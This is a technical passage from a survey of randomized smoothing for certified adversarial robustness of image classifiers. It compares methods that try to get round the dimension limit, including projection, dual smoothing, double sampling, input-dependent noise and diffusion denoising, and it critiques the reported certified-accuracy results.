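In the model with $k$ informative values, an attacker limited to $\epsilon$ per value must move each of those $k$ values by $b$ to change the answer, so the classifier withstands every change of less than $b$ per value. The certificate only covers changes of up to $b\sqrt{k/d}$ per value. If the informative values make up a fiftieth of the picture, that is about a seventh of what the classifier withstands. Adding irrelevant pixels lowers the guarantee further without changing the classifier's actual robustness.

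The weakness arises because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues explain, the certificate depends only on the label's probability. The theorems do not cover a defender who knows something about the network beyond its votes, methods that trace the effects of a change through the layers, or patch defences that take votes over bands of the image.

The theorems also don't show whether a network without a certificate is robust. A better attack may lower the 66% accuracy that Lee and Kim measured for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, but no theorem about noise implies that this accuracy must fall.

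## Attempts to get round the dimension limit

A defender who knows more about a network than its vote shares, such as which input changes it ignores, can sometimes prove stronger robustness than the theorems on dimension allow. The alternative is to keep the formula $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and build a network that stays accurate under much more noise.

### Discarding directions before adding noise

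*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reduces the image to far fewer numbers before smoothing it. The method computes the principal components of the training images, which are the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, and puts the $k$ most important in the columns of a matrix $U$. It then computes the $k$ numbers $U^\top x$, adds Gaussian noise to them, rebuilds an image from each noisy copy and takes a vote. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 450 numbers out of 3,072.

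The ordinary theorem applies to these numbers, so the label is safe from every change $\delta$ with

$$\|U^\top\delta\|_2<R.$$

A change of any size in the discarded directions has no effect. The certified region is therefore a kind of cylinder instead of a ball, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare volumes. On CIFAR-10, the median certified volume was about $10^{1202}$ times that of ordinary smoothing, while accuracy fell by two points. In 3,072 dimensions, multiplying a ball's radius by about 2.5 increases its volume by the same factor.

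The radius $R$ was about the same as in ordinary smoothing, as expected. Adding noise to all 3,072 values and then projecting gives noisy numbers with exactly the same distribution, so ordinary smoothing of a network that begins with the projection would produce the same votes and the same $R$. All the gain comes from knowing that the network's output does not depend on the discarded directions.

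Whether this helps against small changes to every value depends on which directions are kept. In the earlier example, the two classes differ only in $k$ pixel values, by $+b$ or $-b$ each, and ordinary smoothing certifies a change of $b\sqrt{k/d}$ per value. If the system keeps only those $k$ values, an attacker who changes every value by $\epsilon$ moves the kept ones by a length of $\epsilon\sqrt k$. The certified length is then divided by $\sqrt k$ instead of $\sqrt d$, so the certificate covers a change of the full $b$ per value. Keeping the principal components of photographs doesn't have this advantage. Photographs differ a great deal in overall brightness, so the kept directions include one close to a uniform brightening, and raising every value by $\epsilon$ still moves the input by a length close to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ within the kept directions.

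Against a network without the projection, PGD confined to the discarded directions succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD when it could change each input value by roughly four times as much. Projection stops these attacks completely, but an attacker who knows about the projection will use the kept directions.

Pfrommer and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers. They expect larger gains in volume on ImageNet, but the calculation didn't fit in their computer's memory.

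### Splitting the image into two halves

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues) splits each image into two smaller ones that together keep every pixel. In each 2×2 block, the pixels on one diagonal go to the left image and those on the other diagonal to the right. The system adds noise to each smaller image separately, classifies each with its own network, and returns the label whose two vote shares have the highest sum.

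If the label $A$ has shares $p_l$ and $p_r$, an attacker has to make changes whose lengths add up to at least $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_l)+\Phi^{-1}(p_r))$. The cheapest way is to spend half of this on each image. The two changes affect different pixels, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, which gives

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_l)+\Phi^{-1}(p_r)\Big).$$

When both shares equal $p$, this is $\sqrt2$ times the ordinary radius.

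With two equal halves, the upper limit on the radius falls with dimension at the same rate as before, and only the constant differs. Xia and colleagues present this as a slower decline, because their limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$, where $m$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two images, instead of $1/\sqrt d$. When $m=n=d/2$, that sum is $2.83/\sqrt d$. Once the other factors in the limit are included, the gain is again $\sqrt2$. A split into more than two parts might gain more, but it leads to an optimisation problem that they don't solve.

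Even the factor of $\sqrt2$ isn't guaranteed, because each network gets only half the evidence. If a linear classifier adds up $d$ values, each shifted by $b$ towards the right class, its boundary is $b\sqrt d$ away on the whole image and $b\sqrt{d/2}$ away on each half. The formula combines the two half-image distances into $b\sqrt d$, the same as without splitting. Splitting can help only if real networks make poor use of the extra pixels when given the whole image.

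The table gives certified accuracy for ordinary smoothing at the better of two noise levels, and for the two halves at the best of four. The wider choice gives the halves some advantage. Consistency training penalises a network for classifying noisy copies of the same image differently.

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | 42.4% → 50.2% | 48.4% → 52.0% | 38.0% → 38.4% |
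| Consistency training | 57.2% → 59.2% | 54.0% → 58.4% | 42.2% → 44.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser in front | 57.8% → 67.9% | 46.2% → 53.4% | 31.2% → 41.0% |

The last row has the largest gains, but its certificates are not valid as they stand. To denoise better, Xia and colleagues recombine the left and right noisy images before passing them to the diffusion model. A change to the left image can then affect the votes on the right one, which the proof assumes cannot happen. They argue that an attack aimed at the classifier has little influence on the denoiser. That may be true of typical attacks, but a certificate has to cover every attack.

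They also report 21% to 29% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0, where ordinary smoothing scores zero. The zero is due only to their choice of noise, because ordinary smoothing with $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 votes can't certify a radius above 1.91. Cohen and colleagues had reached 19% at radius 2.0 with more noise.

### Votes under a second noise distribution

The ordinary certificate assumes that the network's errors lie beyond a flat boundary as close to the image as the vote share $p$ permits. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests this assumption with a second set of votes. These votes use noise from the same distribution, cut off at a length $T$, so all the noisy copies lie within a ball of radius $T$ around the image. If the network makes no errors on them, no flat boundary can pass through the ball, and the errors must lie further out.

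The improvement with dimension depends on a *concentration condition*. Let $T$ be the length that a stated share of Gaussian noise vectors doesn't exceed. The condition requires that

$$\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=y\ \big|\ \|\varepsilon\|_2\le T\big]=1,$$

so errors may occur only on longer noise vectors. After an attack $\delta$, every copy that still lies within $T$ of the original image keeps the right label. In high dimension, a noise vector is almost at right angles to $\delta$, so the copy's distance from the original image is about $\sqrt{\|\varepsilon\|^2+\|\delta\|^2}$. The right label keeps its majority as long as more than half of the noise vectors are shorter than $\sqrt{T^2-\|\delta\|^2}$.

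Ordinary Gaussian noise leaves little room for this, because nearly all its vectors have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, and so does $T$. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with a generalised Gaussian whose length varies much more. Many of its vectors are shorter than $T$ by a fixed proportion, so the attack can be a fixed proportion of $\sigma\sqrt d$. They prove that for sufficiently large $d$,

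$$R\ge 0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

An $\ell_2$ radius that grows with $\sqrt d$ would cancel the loss in converting it to $\ell_\infty$. The bound is $1.1\sigma$ for CIFAR-10's dimension and $7.8\sigma$ for ImageNet's, compared with $2.33\sigma$ for an ordinary certificate with 99% of the votes.

However, no finite number of votes can show that errors never occur. Suppose the network errs beyond a flat boundary at distance $c$ from the image. If $c$ is large enough, unanimous votes under both kinds of noise are still quite possible, so the defender can't rule this network out. Yet an attack of length $c$ brings the image to the boundary and ends the majority. With a fixed number of votes, the certified radius therefore can't keep growing with $d$. For the most variable noise that the theorem allows for these datasets, 100,000 unanimous votes can't certify more than about $6.3\sigma$, whatever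 the size of the image. Reaching $0.02\sigma\sqrt d$ takes at least 0.8 million votes for an ImageNet picture, and about 47 billion for one twice as wide and high.

Li and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 200,000 to 800,000 votes, the radius increased with dimension over the range they tried. With the usual 100,000 votes, they report consistent gains over the ordinary certificate, but the gains are small. For a network trained on Gaussian noise, at $\sigma=0.5$ and radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 17.1% to 20.3%, and the replication *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) found 20.2%. At radius 0.5, it rose from 41.3% to 42.7% in the original paper, but the replication reached only 40.6%.

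Earlier attempts to add information used the gradient of the smoothed classifier but, according to Li and colleagues, needed many samples for a marginal improvement. In their 2023 survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal name only projection and double sampling as direct attempts to address the dimension problem, and note that double sampling requires more computation.

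### A different noise level for each image

One noise level doesn't suit every image. Some keep their label under $\sigma=1$, while others become unrecognisable at $\sigma=0.5$. The largest radius found by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image isn't a valid certificate, because the attacked image may get a different $\sigma$. Suppose the clean image uses $\sigma=0.5$ and its label gets 99% of the votes, for a radius of 1.16. If an image at a distance of 0.3 is assigned $\sigma=1$, and the right label gets only 40% of the votes there, a change of length 0.3 can alter the answer.

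Some methods avoid this by storing each certified input and a region around it where the noise level stays fixed. As Pfrommer and colleagues point out, the classifier then depends on the order in which images arrive, and it is unclear which classifier the certificate describes.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that if the proof relies only on vote shares, the noise level may vary only very slowly between inputs, and more slowly the larger the image. The length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, with a relative spread of about $1/\sqrt{2d}$. A base classifier could return $A$ only when the noise is shorter than a cutoff, chosen to give $A$ 99% of the votes. On CIFAR-10, raising $\sigma$ by 3% would then be enough for $A$ to lose its majority, even if the image doesn't change. On ImageNet, an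 increase of 0.4% would be enough.

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that varying the noise level with the input has limited potential to improve on a constant level. Their framework works on small and medium-sized problems, but calculating radii on ImageNet remained an open challenge because of numerical instability. For $\ell_\infty$, varying the noise was unlikely to help much anyway, because the theorem of Yang, Duan and colleagues already covers noise that depends on the input in any way.

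Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, a different method from the one that splits images, let the noise level jump between a few values but require it to be constant around each certified image. Within such a region every attacked image gets the same noise as the clean one, so the ordinary theorem applies. To prove that the level is constant, they treat the choice of noise as one more classification problem and smooth that too:

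1. An *estimator* network votes on which noise level suits the image, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Its own noise level is fixed and at least as high as the highest option.
2. The ordinary certificate gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which this choice can't change.
3. The main classifier votes under the chosen noise and receives a radius $R_c$.
4. The system returns the label with the smaller of the two radii.

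The error rates of the two certificates add up, so each is set to half of the usual 0.1%. With 10,000 votes, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

The estimator is itself a smoothed classifier with fixed noise, so its radius is subject to the same dimension limit, and the final radius can't exceed the estimator's. The method offers a compromise between small and large radii. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. "Multiscale" is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

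| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Chosen by the estimator | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale at the three middle radii. But at every radius in the table, at least one fixed noise level does better than the estimator, even though they fine-tuned the classifier only for the estimator's version. A defender who knows which radius matters is better off with fixed noise. On CIFAR-10 the estimator beat all the fixed levels, but only at radii of about 1.75 and above, where it certified less than 9% of the images.

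### Discarding implausible noisy copies

Gaussian noise often pushes pixel values outside their valid range of 0 to 1. A defender might want to discard noisy copies with such values, or copies on which the network is unsure, before taking the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines when a defender can discard some copies and still use the ordinary formula.

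In general, it isn't safe to apply the formula to the surviving votes alone. If the system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for $A$, only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled $A$. The proof limits how fast that 9% can change, but not how fast the 90% can. In one of their examples, the input is a single number and $\sigma=1$. The system labels copies below −1 as 0 and copies above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At an input of −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

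Khilji and colleagues give a simple repair, counting the discarded copies in the total. The shares of the two labels are then 18.4% and 13.6%, and the general formula for two labels gives exactly 0.1. They also applied the idea to a published CIFAR-10 model that discards every copy on which its confidence is 90% or less. At radius 0.5, the uncorrected formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, but the valid figure was 32.0%. Without discarding, it was 39.2%. They attacked 128 images and confirmed that the label changed on twelve of them inside the radius given by the uncorrected formula.

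The uncorrected formula does hold if the set of kept copies is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The range of valid pixel values is convex. A defender can easily produce valid copies by drawing each value from a Gaussian truncated to that range. Drawing ordinary Gaussian copies until one is valid would be impractical, since at $\sigma=0.5$ fewer than one in $10^{500}$ copies of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image would be valid.

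Truncation doesn't get round the dimension limit. It reduces the standard deviation of the noise on a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.27, but brightening the pixel by 0.1 then raises the average noisy value by only 0.03, because the range cuts off more of the noise on the bright side. Relative to the noise, the change is about half as visible as without truncation, so the network has a harder task for the same radius.

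Khilji and colleagues used only CIFAR-10-sized pictures in their image tests. Besides the confidence filter, they tried another designed to allow a stronger proof. Smoothing with this filter certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 948 without a filter.

### Denoising before the vote

Placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier lets randomised smoothing use stronger noise, and the standard certificate still applies to the denoiser and classifier together. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this method with a specially trained denoiser. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead used a ready-made diffusion model, which can remove much stronger noise.

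The noise has to match what the diffusion model expects. Such a model learns from pictures of the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation 1, while smoothing produces $x+\sigma\varepsilon$. Multiplying the smoothed copy by $\sqrt\alpha$ makes the two agree when

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The defender picks the point in the diffusion process that best fits this condition (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). On the usual diffusion scale from −1 to 1, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. In the version Sun and colleagues use, the model then removes all the noise in a single step, and the classifier labels the result.

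Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, without training any part of the system. This was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method and 30 above the specially trained denoiser. Later runs of the same approach certified fewer images at this radius. Sun and colleagues measured 64.4% with $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 votes, and Xia and colleagues measured 46.2% with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. The runs differ in several ways, but a good denoiser evidently needs to be paired with a strong classifier.

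Strong noise destroys detail in an image, and the denoiser may replace it with content that wasn't in the original. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify these altered images and fine-tunes the classifier only on the others. It claims the best certified accuracy among denoising methods at every $\ell_2$ radius tested on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

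The method takes a lot of computation, since every vote requires a pass through both networks. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without sampling, calls the thousands of passes per image prohibitive and argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too much for security. The computation seems the more serious problem, because more votes can make the error rate as small as one likes.

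Denoising has raised certified accuracy on large images more than the other remedies have, but it does not change the conversion from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$. On an ImageNet image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers a change of a third of a brightness level in every pixel value. At radius 1.5, which covers about one level, the best certified accuracy in the tests by Sun and colleagues was 34.8%.

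Even with a perfect denoiser, $\ell_2$ certificates couldn't always cover changes of up to 8 levels per value, which requires a radius of 12.2. The certified balls of two pictures with different labels can't overlap, so both pictures can have this radius only if they are at least 24.4 apart. Two photographs of a distant speed-limit sign might differ only in the digits, which take up 100 pixels, or 300 values. The pictures are then at most 17.3 apart, even if every one of those values changes from black to white. An attacker limited to 8 levels per value could never turn one into the other, but $\ell_2$ certificates can't guarantee both labels against that attacker.
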